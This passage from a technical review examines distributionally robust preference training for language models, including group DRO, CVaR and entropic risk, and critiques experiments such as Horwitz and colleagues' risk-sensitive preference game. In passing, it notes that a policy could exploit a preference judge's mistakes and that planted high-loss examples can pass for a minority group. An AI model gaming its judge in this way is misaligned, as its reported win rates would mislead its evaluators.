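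The result carries over to IPO with a log-linear policy, where the inputs are feature differences and every target is $\frac{1}{2\beta}$. DPO needs a different argument because its loss has no finite minimum here. The parameters grow without limit, but Zhai and colleagues prove that the direction of the parameter vector approaches the one that maximizes the smallest margin. That direction doesn't depend on the weights, as long as the weights converge to positive values. This condition fails if a CVaR adversary permanently gives some pairs zero weight.

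The proof for squared loss also extends to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models throughout training. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary networks may behave differently and that the theory assumes long training. The theory also doesn't apply to the unlabelled prompt shared by two groups, because pairs with opposite winners have feature differences $v$ and $-v$, which are not linearly independent, and no policy can fit both pairs.

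### Regularisation and early stopping

A penalty on large parameters can make prompt weights affect the trained model again. Suppose each prompt has its own parameter, whose target is $y$, and training minimises $\frac{q}{2}(\theta-y)^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\theta^2$, which gives $\theta=\frac{q}{q+\mu}\,y$. Raising the prompt's weight $q$ from 0.1 to 0.5 moves $\theta$ from 99.0% to 99.8% of the target when $\mu=0.001$, and from 50% to 83% when $\mu=0.1$. Zhai and colleagues prove a general version of this for wide networks, showing that if the regularised model still has a very small training loss, its predictions stay close to those of ordinary training without regularisation.

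Stopping early can have a similar effect. If the remaining error on a prompt with weight $q$ shrinks like $e^{-qt}$, then at $t=5$ a prompt with weight 0.1 still has 61% of its initial error, while one with weight 0.9 has 1%. Equal weights would leave 8% on each. By $t=100$, the differences are negligible. Changing the order of learning therefore changes the final policy if training stops before the policy has learnt everything.

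Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in large classifiers. Besides the celebrity photographs and MultiNLI sentence pairs, they tested Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of birds against land or water backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training images, only 56 show waterbirds on land. The table gives accuracy in the worst group.

| Dataset and setting | Training, ordinary | Training, group DRO | Test, ordinary | Test, group DRO |
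|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO needs strong regularisation to do better than ordinary training, but on Waterbirds it did almost 17 points better without it. A model with perfect accuracy can still have some loss, so the two models may not have reached the same limit. The kind of regularisation also matters. Early stopping helped BERT, the language model they used for MultiNLI, but a stronger parameter penalty didn't.

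The regularised comparisons overstate the gain, because regularisation made ordinary training much worse on the small image groups. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, ordinary training reached 63.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 47.8% on the worst CelebA group. Sampling the groups equally often reached 88.0% and 83.3%, and group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%. Fixed weights therefore provided most of the improvement on images, although they failed on MultiNLI.

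Sagawa and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, if the loss is convex, the robust solution is a minimiser of the loss under some fixed weighting. In the shared-prompt example, those weights are $3/7$ and $4/7$. Finding such weights generally requires solving the robust problem first. Without convexity, they may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

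Results on other datasets are less encouraging. Zhai and colleagues cite two benchmark studies in which robust methods mostly failed to beat ordinary training, even with early stopping. They suggest collecting more data, starting from a better pretrained model, or changing the loss so that small groups get larger margins.

### Evidence from language models

Newer work on language models is more favourable to reweighting, but most of it concerns other kinds of training. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) concludes that giving difficult or valuable examples more weight speeds up convergence and improves final performance. *DataFlex* (2026) describes a method by Sow and colleagues that gives high-loss examples more weight and improves convergence and overall performance. These results would be consistent with the theory of Zhai and colleagues if the models had not fitted their training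 data completely. Better overall performance also doesn't show that the worst group improved.

*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison. The researchers continued pretraining a 1.3-billion-parameter model and changed only the rule for weighting sources of text. The baseline also reweighted the sources, so the experiment compares two kinds of reweighting. The researchers measured average accuracy across tasks and call the work preliminary.

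In Jian and Yang's TPO experiments, the group adversary alone barely improved on DPO. The groups were clusters of texts, so their preferences didn't have to conflict, and the small effect fits the argument for independent answers. In the survey experiment with Gemma-2B, GR-IPO had better worst-group results than IPO, but the two methods used different learning rates and there were probably few test pairs.

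*STaR-DRO* (2026) reweights groups in supervised fine-tuning and proposes preference optimisation as an extension. It warns that reweighting is more likely to amplify noise in preference datasets because they usually have even fewer examples per group. For instance, if 50 of 1,000 pairs receive half the total weight, the weighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 190 pairs.

### An experiment for preference training

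A decisive experiment would train ordinary and group-robust versions of the same loss from one reference policy, with equally careful tuning and several random seeds. IPO is a suitable loss because it has a finite target for every pair. The experiment would vary the length of training and the number of trainable parameters, from a small LoRA adapter to the whole model. It would use separate prompts for each group in one condition and shared prompts in another, with and without group labels.

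Two further controls would help identify the cause of any gain. One would replay the adversary's recorded weights but assign them to the wrong groups, much as *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* reassigned weights within prompts. If the worst group improved just as much, targeting that group would not explain the gain. The other would fix each group's weight at its average over the robust run, to test whether the weights need to adapt. At an accuracy near 70%, each group would need about 2,100 test pairs for a standard error of one percentage point.

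The main outcomes would be worst-group accuracy on new prompts and the KL divergence between the two trained policies. If reweighting affects only the order of learning, the policies should converge as training gets longer. If they differ because of a shortage of parameters, the difference should persist with a small adapter and shrink as the adapter grows. On shared prompts where the groups disagree and the policy sees no label, the policies should still differ regardless of training length or model size.

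## Choosing the groups, the radius and the risk level

Before training, a developer has to decide which groups the adversary may reweight, how far it may move from the data, or how much of the tail it may concentrate on. Two developers who run the same algorithm on the same preference pairs can protect different people if they choose differently. They can base the choice on labels, the model's own errors, or an assumption about the smallest group worth protecting.

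### Given groups and inferred groups

The main advantage of given labels is that outsiders can check claims about the groups. If a developer claims that a model serves Egypt and Japan equally well, anyone with prompts from the two countries can test the claim. But group DRO only uses each group's average loss, so it can overlook a badly served minority inside a group, like the 5% of prompts with a loss of 2.1 in the earlier example. Finer labels would expose such a minority, but by the sample bound from Bai and colleagues, they require more data.

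An early attempt to do without labels came from Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*. They train a language model with PPO and add a classifier to the network that predicts rewards. The classifier assigns each response to one of $M$ groups, and training pulls it and the policy in opposite directions:

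$$\text{classifier: }\ \max_\phi\ \mathrm{Var}_g(R_g),\qquad\qquad \text{policy: }\ \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R]-\beta_{\text{policy}}\,\mathrm{Var}_g(R_g).$$

Here $R_g$ is the average return in group $g$. The classifier is trained to find the split with the largest difference in returns, and the policy is trained to raise the average return while reducing that difference. A second component makes the KL penalty proportional to the probability that a response belongs to the best-performing group, so the policy can move farther from its starting point on hard prompts.

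Lowering the better-served group's return never improves the group DRO objective, but it can improve an objective with a variance penalty. For two equally large groups whose returns differ by $D$, it improves the policy's variance-penalized objective whenever $\beta_{\text{policy}}D>1$. This requires $D>100$ at $\beta_{\text{policy}}=0.01$, but only $D>1$ at $\beta_{\text{policy}}=1$.

Zheng and colleagues also ran group DRO on the labels their classifier inferred. The table gives each method's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, against ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4. All the models started from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

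| Method | Harmful prompts | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, 2 groups | 14.5 | 22.8 | 16.4 |
| Without the adaptive KL penalty | 6.7 | 15.4 | 8.4 |
| Without the variance penalty | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Group DRO on the inferred groups | 9.3 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Full method, 10 groups | 31.4 | 23.7 | 7.3 |
| Full method, $\beta_{\text{policy}}=1$ | −9.5 | 10.4 | −9.6 |

The full method beats group DRO on all three tasks, but part of its lead may come from the adaptive KL penalty, because without that penalty it does worse than group DRO on harmful prompts. The scores are also averages over all prompts, so they don't show whether the harder group gained. The only evidence on that is a plot from training in which the two groups' returns move closer together.

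Groups inferred from outcomes may not correspond to any real population. If returns were pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, a classifier that predicted them perfectly could split them at the median and find two groups whose means differ by 1.6. Isolating the worst of 100 responses would produce a difference of about 2.5, and the objective sets no minimum group size. Errors in inferred labels can also hide a real difference. If two equally large groups have losses of 1.2 and 0.4 and the classifier puts 30% of each in the wrong group, the measured losses are 0.96 and 0.64, which shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.32.

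### Groups that follow the model's current difficulty

Developers can also group prompts by how often the model currently succeeds on them, so the groups change as the model learns. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, with a framework called Multi-Adversary GDRO. Their experiments show how changing groups behave, but they train models on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, so they involve no human preferences.

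The framework tracks an estimate of each prompt's pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct, and uses it to sort prompts into ten bins. A prompt changes bins only when its estimate crosses a boundary by a set margin, to prevent switching back and forth. Prompt-GDRO keeps a running average $S_b$ of the training loss in each bin and multiplies the updates from that bin by $e^{0.65\,S_b}$, capped at 15. In a separate method, Rollout-GDRO, the adversary sets how many answers the model generates for each prompt, with the average fixed at four. Panaganti and colleagues tested each method alone on 14,100 training problems and three sizes of the open model Qwen3.

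| Training | pass@8, 1.7B | pass@8, 4B | pass@8, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group relative policy optimisation | 50.74 | 56.31 | 62.04 |
| Prompt-GDRO | 55.68 | 63.70 | 67.60 |
| Rollout-GDRO | 56.14 | 62.27 | 67.75 |

The results, taken from each run's best checkpoint, show gains of 5 to 7 percentage points in average performance, but they don't show that the worst group improved. A smaller test of Prompt-GDRO on the MATH benchmark measured accuracy in the worst group, which was 33.9% with ordinary training, 37.7% with an earlier form of group DRO and 39.6% with the new weighting. The adversary in that test spread its weight over about 24 groups, so the groups cannot have been the ten pass-rate bins.

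In the main experiments, most of the weight went to bins 6 to 8, where pass@8 is between 0.6 and 0.9. Some captions describe the highest bins as the hardest, although by the paper's definition they contain the prompts the model solves most often. These prompts are still difficult, since a pass@8 of 0.6 to 0.9 corresponds to a success rate of only 11% to 25% per attempt. But an adversary that targeted the prompts with the lowest pass rate would have chosen bin 0. Panaganti and colleagues describe the upper bins as a "learnable frontier".

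The training loss helps explain this choice. Group relative policy optimisation scores each answer against the average for its prompt, so the scores for a prompt sum to zero. Until the policy moves away from the version that wrote the answers, the average loss on a prompt is also zero, apart from the KL term, however often the model solves it. The settings in the appendix also normalise each bin's loss by its share of the batch, which gives rare bins more weight at the same loss. The adversary may have favoured the upper bins partly because they are rare early in training. If every attempt at a prompt fails, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the reward term, whatever the weight.

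For Rollout-GDRO, Panaganti and colleagues prove that noise is lowest when the number of answers per prompt is proportional to the square root of the bin's variance. If two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9 and the average is four answers per prompt, the best split is two for the first bin and six for the second. This lowers the variance of the update by 20% compared with four each. But the controller responds to the average loss rather than estimating these variances, and the expected value of that loss barely depends on how many answers the model writes.

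Changing groups are also noisy. With a batch size of 256, the 4B run visits each prompt fewer than seven times on average by step 366. If a prompt's true pass@8 is 0.5, an estimate from six observations has a standard error of 0.20, the width of two bins. Panaganti and colleagues acknowledge that noisy estimates can bias both adversaries. In preliminary tests, they often saw the best performance with about six bins, but they don't treat this as a firm result.

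### What a developer can promise without labels

A developer can protect groups without finding them, as long as they are large enough. CVaR at level $\alpha$ over individual examples is at least the mean loss of every group whose share of the data is $\alpha$ or more. The proof takes two steps. If group $g$ has share $a\ge\alpha$, the data distribution is $P=aP_g+(1-a)P_{\text{rest}}$, so training on the group alone multiplies the weight of any example by at most $1/a\le1/\alpha$. CVaR is the largest mean loss over all reweightings within the cap of $1/\alpha$, and $P_g$ is one of them, so

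$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell]=L_g.$$

If training brings CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ down to 0.5, no group with at least 10% of the data has a mean training loss above 0.5, however the groups are drawn. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) interprets $\alpha$ as the share of the data that belongs to the rarest group the developer wants to protect. The developer doesn't need to know how many groups there are, because all the data outside any given group can count as one other group.

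The CVaR can be lower than the loss of a group whose share is below $\alpha$, because the cap stops the adversary from putting all its weight on that group. If 2% of the examples have a loss of 3 and the rest have a loss of 0.2, an adversary with $\alpha=0.1$ can raise the small group's weight to only 20%. The CVaR is then 0.76, about a quarter of the group's loss. For non-negative losses, a group with share $a<\alpha$ still has the weaker guarantee $L_g\le\frac{\alpha}{a}\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$, which limits the 2% group's loss to five times the CVaR.

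Protecting unlabelled groups this way in machine learning goes back at least to *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018), which proves a similar bound for a chi-squared ball of radius $(1/a-1)^2$. A radius of $1/a-1$ is enough, because the weights that turn the data distribution into the group's have mean 1 and are at most $1/a$, so their mean square is also at most $1/a$. For a group with 10% of the data, the two radii are 81 and 9. A ball of radius 81 covers every group with at least 1.2% of the data, so training becomes more cautious than the developer intended. The paper's radius is too small for a group with more than half the data, but the paper sets it from the smallest group, so the guarantee still holds.

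The table gives the settings that fully cover any group of a given size.

| Smallest share covered | CVaR level | Chi-squared radius | KL radius | Total-variation radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 3 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 9 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 99 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

These radii are much larger than researchers usually try. The largest group radius in the TPO experiments, a total-variation distance of 0.2, fully covers only groups with at least 80% of the data. Smaller groups get some extra weight but no guarantee about their own mean loss.

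Hashimoto and colleagues tested their method on a system that suggests the next word as people type tweets in African-American English or Standard American English. They collected ratings from 1,000 crowd-worker assignments and used them to simulate how many users would stay. The robust method raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, and slightly lowered both for the majority. Retention also affects the choice of $\alpha$, because if badly served users leave, their share of the next dataset shrinks, and a group that $\alpha$ covered in the first round may be too small to be covered in a later round.

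### Noise that looks like a badly served group

A high loss can mean that the policy has more to learn or that the labels are inconsistent. Suppose labellers in group 1 agree 95% of the time. Even a perfect model of their choices has a loss of about 0.20, but the current policy's loss is 0.45. In group 2 the labels are coin flips, so the lowest possible loss is 0.69, and the policy has already reached it.

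Group DRO puts its weight on group 2, where nothing can be learned. With GR-DPO's weight update, equal starting weights and a step size of 0.5, group 1's weight falls to 8% after 20 updates if the losses don't change. The objective cannot fall below 0.69 under any policy, so lowering group 1's loss from 0.45 to 0.20 does not improve it. The updates from group 2 average out to zero, but each one still moves the parameters that both groups share.

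Removing the group labels doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a policy cannot tell which preference labels in group 1 are the dissenting 5%, and training minimises CVaR at 0.1 over individual pairs. The dissenting labels have the highest losses and make up half of the worst tenth. The policy then does best by treating the two responses as equally likely to win, although 95% of labellers chose the same one. At $\alpha=0.2$, it would give the majority's choice a 75% chance of winning. This caution is wasted if the 5% are mistakes, but it is the protection the developer asked for if they come from a minority with different needs. The losses alone don't show which is true. Hashimoto and colleagues note that high-loss examples planted by an attacker can easily resemble a minority group. They leave open whether an algorithm can be fair to unknown groups and also resist such examples.

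One reply is to compare excess loss, also called regret, which is how far each group is above the lowest loss it could have:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_g\ \big(L_g(\pi)-L_g^*\big).$$

In the example the excess is $0.45-0.20=0.25$ for group 1 and zero for group 2, so the adversary moves to group 1.

The floor $L_g^*$ is hard to estimate. With three labels per pair, a developer could calculate it from how often the labellers split. But even when the labels are coin flips, all three agree a quarter of the time, and those pairs look noiseless. The estimated floors therefore come out too low, at 0.48 instead of 0.69 for group 2 and 0.09 instead of 0.20 for group 1. Group 2 then seems to have an excess loss of about 0.22 that training can never remove. The adversary turns to group 2 once group 1's loss falls to 0.31, well above the achievable 0.20.

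Estimating the floor by training a separate model on each group and measuring its loss on new pairs creates the opposite error. Small groups most need protection, but their models learn from few pairs, so the estimate may be well above the true floor. If the floor is 0.3 but the separate model only reaches 0.6, a shared policy with a loss of 0.6 appears to have no excess loss, and the adversary does not upweight the group.

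Using excess loss also changes how a policy compromises between groups that disagree. In the earlier case of one prompt shared by two groups, minimising the larger loss gave a fitted probability of 0.50 for answer A. Minimising the larger excess loss gives 0.56, because the minority's preferences are less consistent than the majority's, so a higher floor is subtracted from its loss. The floor depends on the grouping. If group 2's coin flips come from two halves of a population with firm and opposite preferences, putting the halves in separate groups lowers the floor from 0.69 to zero.

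### Setting the radius and the risk level

A developer can set the radius from the share of the smallest group they want to protect, as in the table, or from the error expected in a finite sample. The two approaches give very different values. Hashimoto and colleagues mention earlier methods whose radius shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Like the shrinking Wasserstein radius described earlier, such a radius protects against an unlucky sample but not against a lasting difference between groups.

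Training can use a loss threshold instead of an explicit radius. Hashimoto and colleagues minimise $\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ell-\eta)^2\big]$ and tune the threshold $\eta$, so examples with a loss below $\eta$ contribute nothing. In a simulation with a smallest group share of 0.2, the best threshold was 0.95. A simple search can find the threshold that matches a given radius if the loss is convex, but with a neural network the threshold has to be tuned as another hyperparameter.

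The natural target for tuning is accuracy in the worst group, but measuring it requires group labels on the validation data, even if training uses none. Labelling a few thousand validation pairs costs less than labelling the whole training set. Without group labels, a developer has to tune on average performance, which may favour the least protective setting, or on the robust loss, which is only comparable between runs with the same radius. Jian and Yang chose TPO's radii by accuracy on unshifted data. Kim and colleagues reported several radii for DPO-PRO, and none was best at every noise level.

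If $\alpha$ is too small, training depends on very little data. At $\alpha=0.01$, a batch of 128 pairs has only one or two in its tail. The tail of a 10,000-pair dataset has 100, and an average over them is about ten times as noisy as an average over all the pairs, if losses in the tail are as spread out as losses overall. Mislabelled pairs also make up a growing share of the tail as training proceeds, because their loss stays high after the model has learned the rest.

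Zheng and colleagues found a similar limit for their variance penalty. They write that the method beats PPO for $\beta_{\text{policy}}$ between 0.01 and 0.1, but at 0.05 it lost slightly more summary comparisons than it won. At 1, it lost more comparisons than it won on both harmful prompts and summaries.

### Whose losses count

Developers cannot determine from a validation score how small a group deserves protection. Setting $\alpha=0.1$ gives a full guarantee to a group that makes up one in ten users but not to one that makes up one in fifty, so choosing $\alpha$ is a judgement about people as well as a technical decision. Horwitz and colleagues write that the choice of risk measure encodes which harms matter. Their framework accepts any convex risk measure, and they leave the choice to whoever trains the model.

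Hashimoto and colleagues connect the worst-group objective to the philosopher John Rawls, who defended the egalitarian rule behind MaxMin-RLHF. They also cite critics who objected that the rule is extremely risk-averse, or that it concerns an abstract worst-off group instead of actual demographic groups or individuals. The second objection applies to training without group labels, because the worst 10% of examples may be a mixture that matches no real community. For this reason, Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the groups that have suffered discrimination are already known.

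The economist John Harsanyi proposed an alternative, in which everyone's welfare counts but gains matter less to people who are already well off. Entropic risk works this way, and it lets a developer state the trade-off as an exchange rate. If two groups' losses differ by 1, the same small improvement counts $e^\tau$ times as much for a person in the worse-off group. The rate is about 7 to 1 at $\tau=2$, 150 to 1 at $\tau=5$ and 22,000 to 1 at $\tau=10$. The RSPG experiments used $\tau=5$ and $\tau=10$, and the last two rates are the highest possible there because win probabilities differ by at most 1.

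## What robustness costs on average, and how the methods compare

Every choice of groups, radius or risk level shifts training effort away from the average pair, and researchers disagree about how much this lowers average performance. Dong lists lower average utility as a limitation of robust DPO. *FinRegQA-EU* describes the average performance loss from group DRO as small, which is consistent with the 2.3-point drop in average accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues measured on CelebA. Horwitz and colleagues claim that their risk-sensitive preference game provides "robustness without a performance tax", but in reviewing earlier work they note that risk sensitivity in reinforcement learning may reduce expected performance.

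### Why a cost is expected

Part of the answer follows from the definitions. Let $A(\pi)$ be a policy's average loss and $R(\pi)$ its worst-case loss, and let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_R$ be the policies that minimise them. The adversary can always leave the training weights unchanged, so $R$ is never below $A$, and

$$A(\pi_A)\ \le\ A(\pi_R)\ \le\ R(\pi_R)\ \le\ R(\pi_A).$$

On the training distribution, the robust policy's average loss therefore lies between the ordinary policy's average and worst-case losses. If the four losses in the running example belonged to $\pi_A$, training against CVaR at 0.25 could raise the mean loss from 0.44 to at most 0.84. The mean does not rise if one policy minimises both the average and the worst-case loss.

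These inequalities hold for exact minimisers. Real training stops short of the minimum, and developers test on new prompts with other measures, so the measured average can also rise. It rose in both settings where Chaudhary and colleagues reported averages for risk-averse RLHF.

A preference game has a similar limit. Let $\pi^*$ be the equilibrium policy of the ordinary game with a KL penalty. No opponent can push the penalised payoff of $\pi^*$ below one half, so for any other policy $\pi$

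$$P(\pi\succ\pi^*)\ \le\ \tfrac12+\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

A risk-averse policy can win more than half its comparisons with the neutral equilibrium only by moving farther from the reference policy. This limit doesn't apply to win rates against weaker opponents, because an equilibrium policy isn't necessarily the best at beating them.

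### The preference-game experiments

Horwitz and colleagues tested their method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of response pairs with helpfulness preferences and harm ratings at three levels of severity. According to the appendix, all the policies they trained started from a supervised fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B, although the main text cites the Llama 2 paper for the base model. They trained LoRA adapters for ten epochs of about 30,000 examples each. PairJudge, a classifier trained on general preference data and PKU-SafeRLHF safety labels, supplied the win probabilities.

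The risk-neutral baselines optimise the average win rate with online IPO, Nash-MD (the original Nash learning algorithm) or the extragradient method. The risk-sensitive versions use entropic risk or CVaR instead of the average.

The evaluation used four sets of held-out prompts, which the paper calls strata: 100 random prompts, 100 on which the preference and safety labels conflict, 100 with the most severe safety violations, and 136 with the mildest. Each policy generated four responses per prompt and was compared with eight opponents. Five were the supervised model at sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 3.0, and the other three were the chat models SmolLM2 and two sizes of Qwen. A policy won a comparison only if PairJudge preferred its response and a separate cost model rated that response as less harmful.

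The table shows the average percentage of wins on the worst 12.5% of prompts in each stratum.

| Training | Random | Conflict | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral IPO | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 33.8 ± 9.7 | 57.2 ± 5.7 | 50.8 ± 7.0 |
| Neutral extragradient | 27.9 ± 8.3 | 32.4 ± 7.9 | 54.9 ± 5.2 | 41.2 ± 6.3 |
| Entropic IPO, $\tau=5$ | 30.8 ± 8.5 | 37.1 ± 8.6 | 54.8 ± 6.3 | 48.8 ± 6.3 |
| Entropic IPO, $\tau=10$ | 37.1 ± 9.5 | 40.3 ± 8.9 | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 53.6 ± 7.1 |
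| Entropic extragradient, $\tau=5$ | 36.8 ± 10.9 | 34.1 ± 7.0 | 57.2 ± 5.5 | 44.5 ± 6.7 |
| CVaR IPO, $\alpha=0.25$ | 36.8 ± 9.1 | 37.2 ± 8.9 | 56.5 ± 5.6 | 49.4 ± 8.1 |
| CVaR IPO, $\alpha=0.125$ | 30.8 ± 9.6 | 34.2 ± 9.0 | 56.8 ± 5.4 | 48.6 ± 8.7 |

Entropic IPO at $\tau=10$ does best on every stratum. The other risk-sensitive IPO settings beat neutral IPO on random and conflict prompts but do slightly worse on both severity strata. The entropic extragradient policy beats its neutral version on every stratum.

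The next table gives the change in the average score on the worst quarter of prompts, in percentage points relative to neutral IPO. The last column gives the robustness ratio, the worst-quarter score as a percentage of the mean score, averaged over the strata. This ratio is 65.6 for neutral IPO.

| Training | Random | Conflict | Severe | Mild | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic IPO, $\tau=5$ | +2.1 | +3.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 | 66.2 |
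| Entropic IPO, $\tau=10$ | +6.6 | +6.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 | 69.7 |
| Entropic extragradient, $\tau=5$ | +6.3 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −4.7 | 66.1 |
| CVaR IPO, $\alpha=0.25$ | +6.3 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 | 67.6 |
| CVaR IPO, $\alpha=0.125$ | +2.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 | 66.1 |

Seven of the 20 changes are losses, although Horwitz and colleagues write that risk-sensitive training "consistently" improves the tail. For their best setting, the gain grows deeper in the tail only on random prompts, from 6.6 points on the worst quarter to 10.0 on the worst eighth. On the other three strata it changes by at most 0.3 points, but they write that it widens on all four.

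### How reliable the tail scores are

The worst eighth of 100 prompts is only about 12 prompts. On random prompts, entropic IPO at $\tau=10$ has a range of 27.6 to 46.6, and neutral IPO has a range of 14.8 to 39.4. The paper describes its error margins in one place as standard deviations across runs and in another as 95% intervals from resampling. Either way, the 10-point difference between the midpoints could be chance if the errors are independent. Both policies answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison might be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one.

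The scores also depend on how much a policy's responses vary. Suppose each response from one policy has a 70% chance of beating every opponent and otherwise loses to all of them, while every response from a second policy beats 70% of the opponents. Both policies have a true win rate of 70% on every prompt. With four responses per prompt, the first policy's measured score on the worst eighth of prompts would average about 32%, and the second's would be 70%. Horwitz and colleagues found that the risk-sensitive policies gave the most consistent responses, so some of their advantage in the tail may come from consistency rather than from doing better on hard prompts. Consistency can be useful in itself, but a consistent policy can still do badly on a hard prompt.

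The tables also report the tail over prompts, whereas the risk-sensitive objective optimizes the tail over opposing responses. Any improvement on the worst prompts therefore has to be indirect, for example through steadier training.

PairJudge supplied the preferences for both training and evaluation. The main text mentions tests with unseen preference models, but the appendix defines the preference win rate with PairJudge. A policy that had learned to exploit PairJudge's mistakes would score well on that win rate. The cost model is a better check because the researchers used it only for evaluation.

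### One opponent or eight

The neutral policies in both tables trained against one opposing response at a time, while entropic IPO at $\tau=10$ and CVaR IPO at $\alpha=0.25$ used eight, according to the appendix. For the plain average, eight samples give the same expected target as one but an eighth of the variance, so the extra samples alone could improve training. They also require more computation, because each pair of responses needs 16 judgements instead of two. The tables therefore cannot separate the effect of risk aversion from the effect of extra samples.

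The appendix also covers neutral policies trained with eight opponents. On random prompts, Horwitz and colleagues find the risk-sensitive and neutral policies "largely indistinguishable" when both use eight. The 10-point gain on the worst eighth also comes from random prompts, so extra samples probably explain much of it. At equal sample counts, the risk-sensitive policies start to do better on conflict prompts, and their advantage is clearest on severe ones. The evidence for risk aversion itself comes mainly from these two strata, and the paper presents it only in charts.

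A more risk-averse CVaR setting uses fewer of the sampled opponents, which makes its estimate noisier. With eight opponents, CVaR at 0.25 averages over the two that are hardest to beat, while CVaR at 0.125 uses only the hardest one. If both runs used eight opponents, this may explain why the 0.125 setting gained only 0.3 points on average in the worst quarter, compared with 2.0 for the 0.25 setting.

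Some charts make the improvement look larger by including EGPO, a policy that Horwitz and colleagues downloaded instead of training under their own conditions. It scored 4.8% on the worst eighth of random prompts, while their retrained version, the neutral extragradient policy in the table, scored 27.9%. Most of the gap between EGPO and the risk-sensitive policies is therefore not due to risk sensitivity.

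The charts by type of harm use even less data. The appendix divides the 100 severe prompts into 17 categories, which is about six prompts per category if each prompt belongs to only one. The worst quarter of a category is then one or two prompts.

### Whether the average fell

The robustness ratio doesn't show whether the average fell. If a policy's mean win rate drops from 80% to 70% while its tail score stays at 50%, the ratio rises from 62.5 to 71.4.

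The tables omit the mean scores, but they contain enough information to recover some of the changes. Let $M_0$ be neutral IPO's mean score on a stratum and $r_0$ its robustness ratio, written as a fraction. If another policy has ratio $r$ and its worst-quarter score differs by $\Delta$, its mean differs by

$$M-M_0=\frac{\Delta-(r-r_0)M_0}{r}.$$

For entropic IPO at $\tau=10$ on random prompts, $\Delta=6.6$, $r=0.619$ and $r_0=0.556$. Its mean would be about 3 points above $M_0$ if $M_0$ were 75%, and it is above $M_0$ for any $M_0$ up to 100%. The same holds on the other three strata, so this policy's mean was no lower than that of neutral IPO trained against one opponent.

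That is not true of every risk-sensitive policy. On mild prompts, entropic IPO at $\tau=5$ and CVaR IPO at $\alpha=0.125$ must have had lower means than neutral IPO, whatever the value of $M_0$. The entropic extragradient policy had a lower mean than neutral IPO on both conflict and mild prompts, by more than a point on the mild ones. It was also trained with a different algorithm, so risk sensitivity may not account for the whole difference.

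Horwitz and colleagues give two accounts of how the policies compare on the random stratum at equal sample counts. In the main text, the risk-sensitive policies match or exceed the neutral one against every opponent, with safety win rates 1 to 3 points higher and no loss in preference. In the appendix, they write that the neutral policies with eight opponents and one of the group variants have the highest mean safety and combined scores. These accounts conflict, because a policy that does at least as well against every opponent cannot have a lower mean over the same opponents. If the appendix is right, risk aversion reduced the average.

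The claim of no "statistically significant" drop in preference doesn't rule one out. If win rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 25 points, the mean over 100 prompts has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. A drop of 3 points could easily go undetected, and the reported safety gains of 1 to 3 points could be noise.

The choice of opponents and prompts also limits what the experiment can detect. Every policy almost always beats the supervised model at temperatures 2.0 and 3.0, so including those opponents shrinks the differences between averages. The eight opponents don't include the neutral policy, so the evaluation never matches a risk-sensitive policy directly against it. Because all the prompts come from a safety dataset, the tests can't show whether a risk-sensitive policy gives less useful answers to ordinary requests about code or travel.

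### The group DRO variants

Horwitz and colleagues also compare opponent risk with two methods they call group DRO. In the main text's results on random prompts, both did somewhat worse than the opponent-risk policies. On the severity strata, they improved on the neutral baselines but were less consistent than opponent risk. Entropic IPO at $\tau=10$ had the best worst-quarter score on three of the four strata.

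The plain variant gives safe, low-, medium- and high-severity examples fixed weights in the ratio 1:2:4:8, with no adversary to adjust them. The high-severity group therefore always has 53% of the weight, even if the policy already handles it well. The variant's results are weak evidence about GR-DPO, because GR-DPO changes its weights in response to the losses.

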